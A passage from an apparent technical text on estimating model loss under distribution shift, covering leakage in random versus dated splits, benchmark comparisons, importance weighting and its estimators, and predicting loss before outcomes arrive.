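Leakage means that information the model won't have in production gets into its training or its inputs. Suppose all deliveries on a given day share a delay. These daily delays are independent and have a variance of 1.5, and the remaining noise has a variance of 2.5. Model A ignores the delays, so its expected loss is 1.5 + 2.5 = 4.0 on any day. Model B estimates each day's delay from the nearest day in its training data and adds it to its predictions.

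With random folds, the training data includes other deliveries from the same day, so the nearest day is the same day. If there are many such deliveries, model B scores about 2.5. In production, the nearest day is an earlier one with an unrelated delay, so B's loss is 2.5 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 5.5. Random cross-validation therefore selects B, the worse model, and underestimates its loss by more than half. Splitting by date gives 4.0 for A and 5.5 for B.

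A random split can also make a language model's loss look too low. The usual loss for these models is log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. If an analyst splits news articles at random, reports of the same event can end up in both the training set and the test set, and training on one report makes the words of another easier to predict. To estimate the loss on future text, the analyst has to score the model on articles that are later than all the training text.

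Splitting by date doesn't remove every leak. If an input is a restaurant's average delivery time, and the analyst computes it over the whole record before splitting, the early examples contain information from later ones. Each past fit has to use inputs as they stood on the date of the fit.

Leaks are common even in the datasets researchers use to compare methods. In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) examined 100 datasets from earlier benchmarks for tabular data and found leaks in 11, including well-known ones on electricity prices and bicycle hire. The causes were errors in preparing the data, near-duplicate rows and unsuitable splits. Of the datasets without such problems, 53 could contain drift because they were collected over time, but only 15 had the timestamps needed to split them by date.

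A random split still suits some uses. *Beyond IID* (2026) illustrates this with two analysts who have the same record of card transactions. Alice wants to find past frauds for investigators to follow up. Her unlabelled transactions come from the same months as her labelled ones, so she can split at random, and a dated split would make her model look worse than it is. Bob wants to stop new frauds as they happen. His cases all lie in the future, so he needs a dated split, and a random one would favour models that exploit leakage.

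Alice's random split relies on exchangeability. If the bank has labelled only the transactions that someone found suspicious, they aren't exchangeable with the unlabelled ones, and Alice can't find the loss on the unlabelled ones however she splits the data.

Some models have to work for new people or places, such as a hospital that supplied no training data, rather than for new dates. The analyst then keeps all rows from one hospital on the same side of the split. *Beyond IID* reports that replacing such grouped splits with random test splits changed the ranking of the models a lot on two datasets, with rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.49, where 1 means an identical order. With random splits, almost every model had an error of zero on one of the datasets, musk.

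### The classical comparisons

Forecasters have long argued over whether dated splits justify their lower efficiency. Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo simulated 1,000 series of 200 values from each of three stationary processes. Ordinary cross-validation estimated the model's loss more accurately than holding out the end of the series, provided the model was correctly specified.

That condition matters because consecutive values in a series are strongly related. If a model predicts each value from the previous ones and captures all of the dependence, its remaining errors are unrelated to one another, so training on a held-out value's neighbours gives no clue to the error on that value. A model that misses some of the dependence has correlated errors, like those on snowy mornings, and with random folds, the neighbours in the training data can help it predict the held-out value.

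In *Evaluating time series forecasting models* (2019), Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič objected that the earlier studies had used stationary and mostly artificial series, and had given the dated method only one test period. They compared 11 estimators on the same three kinds of artificial series and on 62 real ones. For each series, every estimator used only the first 70 per cent of the values to predict the model's loss. They then refitted the model to that whole 70 per cent and measured its actual loss on the remaining 30 per cent. This measured loss is close to the true loss as defined here, except that it is the square root of the realised average over one production period.

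On the artificial series, cross-validation generally beat a single dated split, as in the earlier study. But rolling-origin methods, which that study had not included, did best on one of the three processes and worst on another. On the real series, the single dated split and a repeated version of it were the most accurate. The repeated version picked ten dates at random, and for each one fitted the model to the preceding 60 per cent of the series and scored it on the next 10 per cent.

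Of the 62 real series, 31 passed a test of stationarity and 31 failed. Ordinary cross-validation had the best average rank on the series that passed, followed by the repeated dated split. On the series that failed, the two dated splits were the best and cross-validation was among the worst.

Cross-validation tended to underestimate the loss, while the dated methods tended to overestimate it, probably in part because they score models fitted to less data than the final one. The single split, for example, fits a model to 70 per cent of the first 70 per cent of the series, or about half of it. On a series with drift, this overestimate may partly offset the tendency of every split to understate the drift ahead, which would explain some of the dated methods' accuracy.

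Cerqueira and colleagues repeated the artificial experiment with series of 100 to 3,000 values and found no noticeable effect of length, although one would expect cross-validation to have its greatest advantage on short series. Their models always predicted the next value from the latest ones, on half-hourly, hourly or daily data. The latest values reflect recent changes, so a model with slower-moving inputs could lose more accuracy to drift than theirs did.

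### Random and dated tests can rank models differently

Analysts often use held-out loss to choose between models, which doesn't require its exact value. If a split understates every model's loss by 0.3, the analyst still chooses correctly. The choice can go wrong when a split understates some models' loss more than others', as random folds did with model B. *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting* (2021) treats choosing the right model as a separate question from estimating its loss accurately, which had been the focus of earlier comparisons.

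Rubachev and colleagues tested it on eight industrial datasets. Five were regression tasks, with house prices, restaurant cooking times, grocery courier arrival times, journey times and temperature as the targets. They split each dataset three times by date and three times at random, with the same numbers of rows, and trained four kinds of model 15 times on each split: XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees; a plain neural network; a neural network with a richer encoding of numerical inputs; and TabR, which looks up similar training rows when it makes a prediction.

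The models ranked differently on the dated test sets than on the random ones. XGBoost's advantage over the neural networks was smaller on the dated test sets for six of the eight datasets, including house prices, cooking times and courier arrivals. When the test rows were random, TabR beat the plain network on two datasets, and even XGBoost on the weather data. The results also varied more between training runs on the dated test sets, most of all for house prices, courier arrivals and shop offers.

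Rubachev and colleagues suggest that tree models may exploit leakage in random splits, and that looking up old rows helps less when new rows differ from them. Their experiment compares only final scores, so it doesn't directly support either explanation. Whatever the explanation, the model that scores best on random test splits can differ from the one that would do best next year.

### Do validation splits need dates too?

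Besides the test set, analysts usually set aside a validation set to choose settings and decide when to stop training. The case for choosing the test set by date is strong, but two recent studies seem to disagree about whether to choose the validation set the same way.

In *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, Cai and Ye kept TabReD's later test data and changed only the split of the earlier data into training and validation sets. TabReD trains on the oldest rows and validates on the newest ones before the test period. When Cai and Ye drew the validation rows at random instead, performance on the later test data improved by an average of 2.17 per cent across 11 methods. (They measured the fall in root-mean-square error for regression, and for yes-or-no tasks the rise in AUC, a score for how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones.)

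They traced the gain by moving one set at a time. When they kept the validation and test sets fixed and moved the training data closer to the test period, which shortened what they call the training lag, performance rose by 1.62 per cent. When they kept the training and test sets fixed and moved the validation set so that its distance from the training data was more like that of the test set, they reduced what they call validation bias and gained another 0.59 per cent. They made these comparisons with three neural methods.

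The paper's own split trains on data right up to the test period and validates on the oldest rows, to check whether the model still works at some distance in time. In a direct comparison, putting the validation data before the training data instead of after it lowered performance by 0.91 per cent, less than the gain from reducing the lag. The complete design improved on TabReD's split by an average of 2.18 per cent, practically the same as with random validation.

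Random validation raised the standard deviation of the results by 154 per cent on average, and the dated design raised it by 17 per cent. The 154 per cent overstates the practical difference because it includes variation between three random splits as well as between training runs, and because the largest increases were for boosted trees, whose results barely vary between runs on a fixed split. XGBoost's standard deviation on the house-price data rose from 0.0004 to 0.0016, while its error was about 0.23. For the plain neural network, the average increase was only 2 per cent.

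Most of XGBoost's average gain from random validation also comes from two datasets. It improved by 7.2 per cent on house prices and 7.6 per cent on shop offers, but its average change on the other six datasets was close to zero, and its error rose slightly on courier arrivals. Both datasets with large gains have very uneven numbers of rows over time, so a validation set with a fixed number of rows can cover a much longer or shorter period than the analyst intended.

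*Beyond IID* seems to show the opposite. Its benchmark, BeyondArena, compares 11 models on 142 datasets, of which 21 call for test splits by time and 18 for splits by group. In a side experiment, replacing the validation splits that respect time or groups with random ones worsened test performance in nearly all cases. The models' overall ranking stayed the same by the paper's summary measure, although a tuned ensemble of randomised trees overtook an untuned LightGBM, a boosted-tree method.

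This evidence is weaker than the benchmark's size suggests. The side experiment used three of the 11 models and only the first test split of each dataset, and it pooled dated tasks with grouped ones. At least seven of the 21 dated datasets also appear in TabReD, so the two studies are not fully independent.

More importantly, a "dated" validation split means different things in the two studies. BeyondArena uses blocked folds. It usually cuts the training period into eight stretches of time, fits eight models that each leave out one stretch, and averages their predictions. Seven of the eight models have trained on the newest stretch, whereas with random folds all eight would have trained on about seven-eighths of it. The newest data therefore have about the same weight with either kind of fold, so training lag, the larger of the two effects in Cai and Ye's experiments, can hardly affect the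 comparison.

In Cai and Ye's results, the comparable pair is random validation and their own dated design, because both train on data from right up to the test period. The two designs' averages are almost equal, and the differences between methods match BeyondArena's fairly well.

| Type of model | Cai and Ye: gain with random validation | Cai and Ye: gain with their dated validation | *Beyond IID*: effect of respecting time or groups |
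|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 1.73% | 2.14% | clear improvement |
| Linear model | 1.44% | 1.64% | clear improvement |
| Forests of randomised trees | 2.50% | 2.17% | little difference |
| Plain neural network | 4.30% | 3.50% | not tested |

The studies mostly agree on the models they share, although one used random forests and the other used extremely randomised trees. Keeping the newest data out of training hurts performance on some datasets. When training includes those data, time-based validation helps some models a little and makes little difference to others. The plain network did better with random validation, but part of its average gain comes from a loan-default dataset on which it did hardly better than chance under any split. Cai and Ye consider its score there too low for a useful comparison with other methods, though they still count the improvement as significant.

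In their experiments, methods that look up old rows gained the most from the change to random validation, and the ranking of the models moved closer to the usual one on data without drift. These methods therefore did poorly in TabReD partly because the recent rows, which are probably the most useful ones to look up, were missing.

Neither study measured how close the validation loss came to the later loss. A random validation set can pick a good model and still give an estimate that is far too low, as in the first row of the table of splits. To estimate the later loss, the analyst can go back to several past dates, repeat the entire procedure at each one, including the choice of settings and any refit on the newest data, and score the result on the data that followed. BeyondArena's dated tests do this by moving the test period back in steps, always leaving at least half of the data for training.

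Many methods use the validation loss to decide when to stop training, but a refit that includes the validation data leaves no held-out data to measure that loss on. The analyst can reuse the number of training steps from the earlier fits, or skip the refit and average the fold models, as BeyondArena does. *Beyond IID* cites an experiment in which an average of five models clearly beat a single model under either approach, but neither approach was consistently better. It calls the best combination an open question.

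### Drift without a precedent

When we use any split, we assume that the future will differ from the past in the same ways that one part of the past differed from another. In the original Example B, the slope was 2 throughout the record and began to change only after the fit, so every method in the table of splits would estimate a loss of 1.00, with or without a gap, while the true loss over 20 periods is 1.36.

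Cerqueira and colleagues prefer dated splits for series with complex changes, but they recognise this limit, which their comparison can't remove. Rolling-origin scores measure how well a model predicted through the changes that happened to occur. If a ten-year record contains one recession, at most a few of the scores include it, and those scores are little guide to how well the model would predict in a deeper one. Similarly, a dated split would not have shown Google's engineers that their first flu model would miss the 2009 pandemic, because it would have tested the model only on ordinary flu seasons.

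## Reweighting past data to match new inputs

If drift changes only the distribution of the inputs, the analyst can reweight past data as well as split the record. The inputs of new cases usually arrive before their outcomes, so the analyst can use them to give more weight to past examples that resemble the new cases and less to the rest.

### The weighting identity

Suppose 80 per cent of a firm's past deliveries were short trips, on which its model has an expected squared error of 2, and the rest were long trips, with an expected squared error of 12. The held-out loss is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 4. In production half the trips are long, so the true loss is 7. The firm can obtain this figure from its old data by counting each short trip 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times and each long trip 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times:

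0.8 × 0.625 × 2 + 0.2 × 2.5 × 12 = 7

The same calculation works for continuous inputs. Let p(x) be the density of the old inputs, q(x) the density of inputs over the production period, and L(x) the model's expected loss at input x. Multiplying and dividing by p(x) gives

true loss = ∫ L(x) q(x) dx = ∫ L(x) [q(x)/p(x)] p(x) dx

The right-hand side is an average over the old inputs, with each loss multiplied by the importance weight w(x) = q(x)/p(x). The weights average 1 over the old inputs because ∫ w(x) p(x) dx = ∫ q(x) dx = 1.

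The derivation uses the same L(x) for both periods, so it assumes that the distribution of outcomes given inputs hasn't changed. It also divides by p(x), so p must be positive wherever q is, meaning that every input that occurs in production must have been possible in the past. *Covariate Shift* (Rosenberg, 2021) gives the same condition with the letters p and q swapped.

Suppose the second assumption fails because 10 per cent of the new deliveries go to an island that the firm has never served, with an expected squared error of 30, and the rest divide equally between short and long trips. The true loss is 0.45 × 2 + 0.45 × 12 + 0.1 × 30 = 9.3. The weighted old data give only 6.3, because they contain no island deliveries. Fang, Lu and colleagues, in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, prove that the weighted loss is always too low in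 this situation if the loss is positive everywhere. The correct weights would average 0.9 here, which would be a warning, but most methods of estimating weights make them average 1. The estimate is then 7, which is the loss on the other 90 per cent of deliveries. Fang and colleagues' method needs some production examples with known outcomes to cover the island.

### Estimating, refitting and choosing

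In Example A the outcome is x² plus noise of variance 1, and the inputs move from N(0,1) to N(1,1). The weight is the ratio of the two normal densities:

w(x) = exp(−(x − 1)²/2 + x²/2) = exp(x − 1/2)

An old example at x = −2 gets a weight of 0.08, one at x = 0.5 gets 1, and one at x = 2 gets 4.5. The flat line fitted to the old data, which predicts 1 everywhere, had a held-out loss of 3. With these weights, its held-out loss approaches its true loss of 8 as the sample grows. The calculation uses no production outcomes.

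The weights can also be used to fit the model. Weighted least squares chooses the coefficients that minimise the sum of w(x_i) × (y_i − f(x_i))². If X is the matrix of inputs with a column of ones, D the diagonal matrix of weights and y the vector of outcomes, the solution is (XᵀDX)⁻¹XᵀDy. For example, ordinary least squares fits the line x + 1 to four noiseless points from the parabola, (−1, 1), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 4). With weights of 0.22, 0.61, 1.65 and 4.48, the line becomes 1.80x + 0.16. At x = 2, where the outcome is 4, the weighted line predicts 3.76 and the ordinary line predicts 3. The weighted line is much worse at x = −1, but few new inputs will fall there.

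With a large sample from Example A, the weighted line tends to 2x, the best line for the new inputs, and the true loss falls from 8 to 3. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) established the broader result that, when the model is misspecified, the weighted fit converges to the best model for the new inputs, while the unweighted fit generally doesn't.

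An analyst who checks the new line, 2x, on unweighted old data will reject it, because its loss there is 8 and the flat line's is 3. In production, these losses are reversed. *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation* (Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller, 2007) therefore weights the losses in cross-validation too. The paper proves that leaving out one example at a time and weighting its loss gives an unbiased estimate of the expected loss of a model fitted to n − 1 examples. The proof holds for any loss function and any fitting method, provided the weights are correct.

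One regression experiment fitted straight lines to 150 noisy points from a curve. The training inputs centred on 1, and the test inputs centred on 2 with half the spread. Cross-validation was used to choose how strongly to reweight the training points. Over 1,000 runs, the average test error was 0.356 with ordinary cross-validation and 0.077 with weighted cross-validation. Using the test outcomes to choose would have given 0.069. These figures are for known input densities. Estimating the densities using 100 unlabelled test inputs gave similar results, with slightly larger errors.

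### Effective sample size

A few examples with large weights can dominate a weighted average. If the losses all have the same variance and are unrelated to the weights, the average is as precise as an unweighted one over

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

examples. This is the effective sample size. In a large sample it is close to n/E[w²], because the weights average 1. In the delivery example E[w²] = 0.8 × 0.625² + 0.2 × 2.5² = 1.56, so 1,000 old deliveries count as 640.

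When the mean of a normal input moves by d standard deviations, E[w²] = exp(d²), so the effective sample size is n × exp(−d²).

| Shift d | Effective size of 1,000 old examples | Old examples expected above the new mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 779 | 309 |
| 1 | 368 | 159 |
| 2 | 18 | 23 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1.3 |

Half the new inputs lie above the new mean, and at d = 3 only one or two old examples represent that half. The effective sample size computed from a sample's weights is never below 1, so at such shifts it overstates how useful the data are.

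Small shifts in many inputs add up. For independent normal inputs, d² is the sum of the squared shifts, measured in standard deviations. If 20 inputs each move by half a standard deviation, d² = 5, and 1,000 examples count as about 7. Plots of one input at a time would still show the old and new data overlapping well.

The effective sample size can also overstate the precision of the weighted estimate at a moderate shift. In Example A, the flat line's largest losses are at large inputs, where the weights are also largest. With 1,000 old examples, the weighted estimate of its loss centres on 8 with a standard error of 3.9, whereas an average over 1,000 production outcomes would have a standard error of 0.7. The effective sample size is 368, but the weighted estimate is only as precise as an average over about 32 production outcomes. It is also skewed, because a few rare, large terms make up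 much of the average, so most samples give a figure below 8. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) cites experiments in which weighted estimates consistently understated the expected error.

Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, turn the second moment of the weights into a guarantee. If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and no weight exceeds M, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true loss of a fixed model exceeds its weighted loss on n examples by no more than

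2M ln(1/δ)/(3n) + √(2 E[w²] ln(1/δ)/n)

The second term dominates when n is large, and it depends on the data only through n/E[w²], the effective sample size. With 1,000 deliveries and 95 per cent confidence, the bound is 0.10, compared with 0.08 for unweighted data from the right distribution. They also prove that, under mild conditions, the largest error over a class of models is at least of order √((E[w²] − 1)/n) with positive probability. A better proof therefore could not remove the dependence on E[w²].

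The weights in Example A have no upper limit, since exp(x − 1/2) keeps growing with x. For such cases, Cortes and colleagues give a second error bound, which requires only that E[w²] be finite but shrinks more slowly as n grows. For normal inputs, E[w²] is finite only if the old standard deviation is more than 0.71 times the new one. A record of mild winters may therefore be of little use for a year with more extreme temperatures at both ends, even if the average is the same. In one of their classification experiments, the old inputs had 0.3 times the spread of the new ones, and a weighted classifier trained on 5,000 examples still had an error near 50 per cent. When the old inputs had 0.75 times the spread, it learned fairly quickly.

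Both guarantees assume a bounded loss, but squared error is unbounded. The figure of 32 production outcomes in Example A shows how much worse the results can be without that assumption.

### Clipping and flattening the weights

Analysts often accept some bias in return for a smaller variance. One way to do this is clipping, which replaces every weight above a limit M with M. In Example A, setting M = 4.5 affects only the 2.3 per cent of old examples with x above 2. With 1,000 examples, clipping reduces the standard error of the estimated loss from 3.9 to 0.8, but the estimate centres on 4.6 instead of 8. The typical total error (the root of the squared bias plus the variance) is 3.5 with clipping and 3.9 without, so clipping helps slightly. With 10,000 examples, the unclipped standard error is only 1.2 but the bias from clipping is still 3.4, so clipping makes the total error much larger.

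The bias is large because the clipped examples represent 16 per cent of the new inputs and about three-quarters of the new loss. In an experiment with known weights, Cortes and colleagues similarly found that clipping made no difference until it reached the largest 1 per cent of the weights, and then performance got worse. They expect clipping to be more useful when the large weights come from estimation error. Their alternative divides the weights into groups by size and gives each example the average weight of its group. On the same task, learning was faster with this method than with ordinary weighting.

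Flattening, which Shimodaira introduced, raises each weight to a power γ between 0 and 1. In Example A, fitting with the weights w(x)^γ gives the best line for inputs centred on γ. If γ = 0.5, that centre is halfway between the centres of the old and new inputs.

| Power γ | Line in a large sample | True loss | Effective size of 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no weighting) | 1 | 8 | 1,000 |
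| 0.5 | x + 0.75 | 4.06 | 779 |
| 1 (full weighting) | 2x | 3 | 368 |

Half-strength weights give almost 80 per cent of the improvement from full weighting, with more than twice the effective sample size. With 1,000 examples, full weighting is still better here, because sampling error adds only about 0.2 to the loss of the line 2x. A lower power can work better when the sample is small or the shift is large. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller chose the power by weighted cross-validation in the experiment above.

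Kimura and Hino describe a third option, relative weights, which divide q(x) by a mixture (1 − λ)p(x) + λq(x) instead of by p(x). These weights can't exceed 1/λ, so the limit is 10 when λ = 0.1.

Dividing the weighted sum of losses by the sum of the weights, instead of by n, is called self-normalisation. It doesn't affect which model has the lowest weighted loss, as Rosenberg notes, but it often makes the estimate of that loss more stable. In Example A it reduces the standard error only slightly, from 3.9 to 3.7.

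### Estimating the weights from unlabelled inputs

In practice the analyst doesn't know p or q and has only a sample from each. Estimating the two densities separately and dividing one by the other works badly with many input variables, because density estimation is hard in high dimensions and small errors in p become large errors in the ratio where p is small. The usual methods estimate the ratio directly. They all require production inputs but not outcomes, so the analyst has to wait for some inputs to arrive or use a stand-in, such as last winter's inputs for next winter's.

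One method uses a classifier that separates old inputs from new ones, as Cai and colleagues' does. In a pool with equal numbers of both, Bayes' rule gives the probability that an input x is new as

c(x) = q(x)/(p(x) + q(x))

Solving for the ratio gives w(x) = c(x)/(1 − c(x)), the odds that the input is new. In Example A, the logarithm of these odds is x − 1/2, which is linear in x, so logistic regression can represent the weights exactly. The steps below follow the University of Pennsylvania's *Distribution Shift* (2024) and add out-of-sample predictions, a check on the weights and a correction for unequal sample sizes.

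1. Pool the old inputs and the new inputs, label the old ones 0 and the new ones 1, and leave out the outcomes.
2. Divide the pool into folds. For each fold, train a classifier on the other folds and use it to predict the probability c that each old input in this fold is new.
3. Give each old example the weight c/(1 − c), multiplied by the number of old inputs and divided by the number of new ones.
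4. Check that the weights average roughly 1, and compute the effective sample size. If it is very small, collect new outcomes instead.
5. Multiply the held-out losses by the weights to estimate the loss of a fixed model, or minimise the weighted training loss to refit it.

The folds matter because a flexible classifier can memorise which of its training inputs are old. It would then give them all probabilities, and hence weights, near 0. The weights are also sensitive to small errors in probabilities near 1. At x = 3 in Example A, the correct probability is 0.924 and the weight is 12.2, but a classifier that gives 0.95 produces a weight of 19.

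If the date is one of the classifier's inputs, the classifier can separate old examples from new ones perfectly, and no old example gets any weight. The analyst therefore has to leave the date out and assume that, given the remaining inputs, the outcome has the same distribution in both periods.

Kernel mean matching, another approach, finds weights that make weighted averages over the old inputs equal to averages over the new ones. Matching a few averages isn't enough. In Example A, the weights 1 + x give the old inputs a weighted mean of 1, as required, but they are negative below x = −1 and give x² an average of 1 instead of 2. Kernel mean matching therefore compares a very large set of averages. The set is defined by a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are, and the analyst has to choose the kernel's width. Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008) point out in *Direct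 importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation* that ordinary cross-validation can't be used to choose the width, because the method gives weights only at the old inputs used in the calculation and not at inputs held out from it.

Their alternative, the Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP), fits a function ŵ(x) that gives a weight at any input. The function is a sum of bell-shaped curves centred on some of the new inputs, with coefficients that can't be negative. KLIEP chooses the coefficients that maximise the average of log ŵ(x) over the new inputs, while keeping the average of ŵ(x) over the old inputs at 1. In the delivery example, with just two kinds of trip, it would maximise 0.5 log a + 0.5 log b subject to 0.8a + 0.2b = 1, which gives the same weights as before, a = 0.625 and b = 2.5. The problem has a single optimum. The analyst can choose the width of the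 curves by holding out some new inputs, which are often plentiful even when old examples are scarce, and comparing the average of log ŵ(x) over them for different widths. In Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues' simulations, KLIEP tended to estimate the weights better than the other methods they tried, including one based on logistic regression.

Least-squares importance fitting minimises the average of (ŵ(x) − w(x))² over the old inputs, and the analyst can do this without knowing w. Expanding the square gives a cross term containing the old-input average of ŵ(x)w(x), which equals the new-input average of ŵ(x), and a last term that doesn't involve ŵ. The analyst can therefore minimise the old-input average of ŵ(x)² minus twice the new-input average of ŵ(x). According to Kimura and Hino, all these methods become much less accurate when the two distributions are far apart. One proposed remedy builds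 a chain of intermediate datasets between old and new and multiplies the ratios between successive datasets.

### When refitting needs weights

Weighting can make a correctly specified model worse. *Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024) shows that when a linear model is correct, the loss of the unweighted fit on the new inputs exceeds the noise by order 1/n. Shimodaira had already shown that the unweighted fit is the best choice in large samples when the model is correct.

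The unweighted quadratic fitted to 100 old examples in Example A had an excess loss of about 0.065 on the new inputs. The large-sample formula for the weighted curve gives 2.7 times as much, about 0.18, because 100 weighted examples count as only 37 unweighted ones. The weights have no bias to remove here, so they only add variance.

This suggests using a flexible model without weights. Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues reply that a very flexible model has a large variance, so the analyst still has to choose how flexible the model should be, and needs weighted validation losses to do so.

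In *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022) study kernel ridge regression, which fits a flexible curve and penalises its roughness. They assume that the true regression function belongs to the family of curves being fitted. If no weight exceeds B and the penalty is well chosen, the unweighted method's worst-case error is within a logarithmic factor in n of the lowest that any method can achieve. The analyst needs to know B to set the penalty, but not the individual weights.

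The shift still increases the worst-case excess loss. For a family with D free coefficients, this loss is proportional to BD/n, so the shift has the same effect as dividing the sample size by B. For one common degree of smoothness, the excess loss is proportional to (B/n)^(2/3), so a shift with B = 8 makes the excess loss four times as large. The best penalty for that shift is half what it would be without the shift. Less smoothing helps because the new inputs can fall where old data are sparse, and a heavy penalty flattens the curve most in those places.

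Setting a fixed limit on the roughness works as well as penalising it when there is no covariate shift, but it can fail when there is. Ma and colleagues construct cases with shift in which the fixed limit does much worse, even when it equals the roughness of the true function. If B grows in proportion to n^(2/3), the penalised method's error still goes to zero, but the error with the fixed limit does not.

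When the weights are unbounded but E[w²] is finite, as in Example A, their guarantee is for a weighted method that clips the weights at √(n × E[w²]). They don't prove that the unweighted method fails there. With 1,000 examples and the weights of Example A, the limit would be 52, and only about four old inputs in a million would have weights that high. This limit is far higher than the 4.5 above, and it rises with n, so the bias from clipping disappears as the sample grows.

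These results don't cover a straight line fitted to a parabola, because the parabola isn't in the family of straight lines. Weighting helps most when the analyst must use a simple model, perhaps because a regulator requires one or there are few inputs. Kimura and Hino cite a later paper by Gogolashvili and colleagues (2023), which shows that even flexible kernel methods need weights if the true function is outside their family.

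### The dispute over neural networks

Large neural networks can fit every training example exactly, and weighting may then have no effect on the fit. Similarly, the line y = 2x passes through the points (0, 0) and (2, 4) with no error, so it minimises the weighted loss whatever the weights.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested this on classifiers. They trained networks to distinguish photographs of cats and dogs, and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. The weights had a clear effect early in training, but it had nearly vanished after 1,000 passes through the data. On average, 82 per cent of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, where each model was a majority vote of nine networks. Single networks with the same class weights but different random starting points agreed 78 per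 cent of the time, though their predictions are noisier than majority votes. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not restore the effect of the weights. Batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network during training, restored some of it, as did a penalty on large coefficients. Byrd and Lipton found relying on the penalty unsatisfactory, because the strength of the weighting then depends on a penalty unrelated to the shift.

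Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, developed a theory for classes that the model can separate perfectly. Under the usual classification losses, gradient descent moves a linear classifier towards the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. Giving an example a weight of 3 is like including it three times, which doesn't move that boundary, so the weights affect only how quickly training approaches it.

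Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, replied that the weights lose their effect because of the loss function, not the size of the model. The usual losses fall exponentially as a classifier becomes more confident in a correct answer. With a loss that falls more slowly, as an inverse power of the confidence, the weights continue to affect the final boundary. In their experiments, weighting this slower loss gave up to 9 per cent higher test accuracy than weighting the usual one.

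That remedy doesn't carry over to regression with squared error, which is exactly zero at a perfect fit and so has no tail to change. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) analyse this case in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*. When a linear model has more coefficients than examples, many settings of the coefficients fit the data perfectly. Each step of gradient descent adds some multiple of each training input to the coefficients, and the weights change only the multiples. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one of the settings reachable from a given starting point fits every outcome, so weighted and unweighted training both end there. Zhai and colleagues extend the result to very wide networks, where the difference between the weighted and unweighted networks' predictions goes to zero as the width grows. Adding a penalty changes this only if it is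 strong enough to make the fit to the training data noticeably worse.

The result applies to networks trained until their training loss is practically zero, which is rarely wise with noisy outcomes such as delivery times. If the analyst stops training early or uses a substantial regularization penalty, the weights on past examples keep some influence. Even when these weights don't affect the fit, they remain valid for estimating the finished model's loss on held-out examples, because the network hasn't fitted those.

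### Weighting does not correct concept drift

In Example B only the slope changes, so q(x) = p(x) and every weight is 1. The weighted fit is still 2x and the weighted held-out loss is still 1, although the true loss over 20 periods is 1.36.

When inputs and outcomes drift together, weighting corrects only for the inputs. In the earlier example with both a new slope and new inputs, the true loss rose to 3, but the weighted estimate stayed at 1 because the old loss was 1 at every input. Liu and colleagues' comparisons suggest that this problem is common, at least when the old and new data come from different places.

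Weights can make an estimate worse when the drift isn't covariate shift. In the earlier sensor example, the label shift also moves the readings, so an analyst could easily mistake it for covariate shift. The true loss rises to 1.5, but the weighted estimate stays at 0.5 because the old loss was 0.5 at every reading. The weights also cut the effective sample size from 1,000 to 135, which makes the estimate less precise.

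## Estimating the loss before outcomes arrive

With reweighting, an analyst can estimate the loss in production before the outcomes are known. Outcomes can take a long time to arrive. A bank, for example, may learn of a loan default only months after lending. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that engineers often watch for changes in the inputs while they wait, but these changes correlate only weakly with changes in the loss.

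Suppose outcomes in Example B arrive ten periods late. In period 20, the newest loss the analyst can measure is 1.25, from period 10, while the current loss is 2.0.

Some outcomes never arrive, such as repayments from applicants a lender rejected. In *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, Prati and de Faria (2026) warn that scoring only the cases with known outcomes can bias the result. Delays can also cause bias. If a firm learns each delivery time when the driver arrives, its most recent recorded outcomes come disproportionately from quick deliveries. For classification, Prati and de Faria count each pending case using the model's class probabilities, so the bias depends on how well calibrated those probabilities are. Regression needs a different method because an ordinary regression model outputs a single number and no probabilities.

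### Predicting the loss with a second model

Direct loss estimation trains a second model to predict the first model's loss. NannyML's *Inventing Performance Estimation for Regression*, by a company that develops monitoring software, describes the procedure:

1. Take past examples with known outcomes that played no part in fitting the first model, and compute the first model's loss on each.
2. Fit a second model, h, to predict this loss from the original inputs and the first model's prediction.
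3. Apply h to the new inputs and average the results.

In the delivery example with short and long trips, h would predict an expected squared error of 2 for short trips and 12 for long ones. If half the new trips are long, the average is 7, the same as the weighted estimate.

The second model predicts the size of the error, not its sign. NannyML found size much easier to predict, and the squared-loss identity explains why. If the first model is good, its errors average about zero at every input, so their sign is nearly unpredictable. For example, long trips might arrive 3.5 minutes early as often as 3.5 minutes late. The average error is then 0, but the squared error is always about 12, which the second model can learn. If the sign were predictable, the analyst could use it to correct the first model. Predicting size also prevents positive and negative errors from canceling in the final average.

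The second model must predict the mean loss. If the analyst fits it by minimising absolute error, it will predict the median loss instead. For squared-error loss with normally distributed errors, the median is only 45 per cent of the mean.

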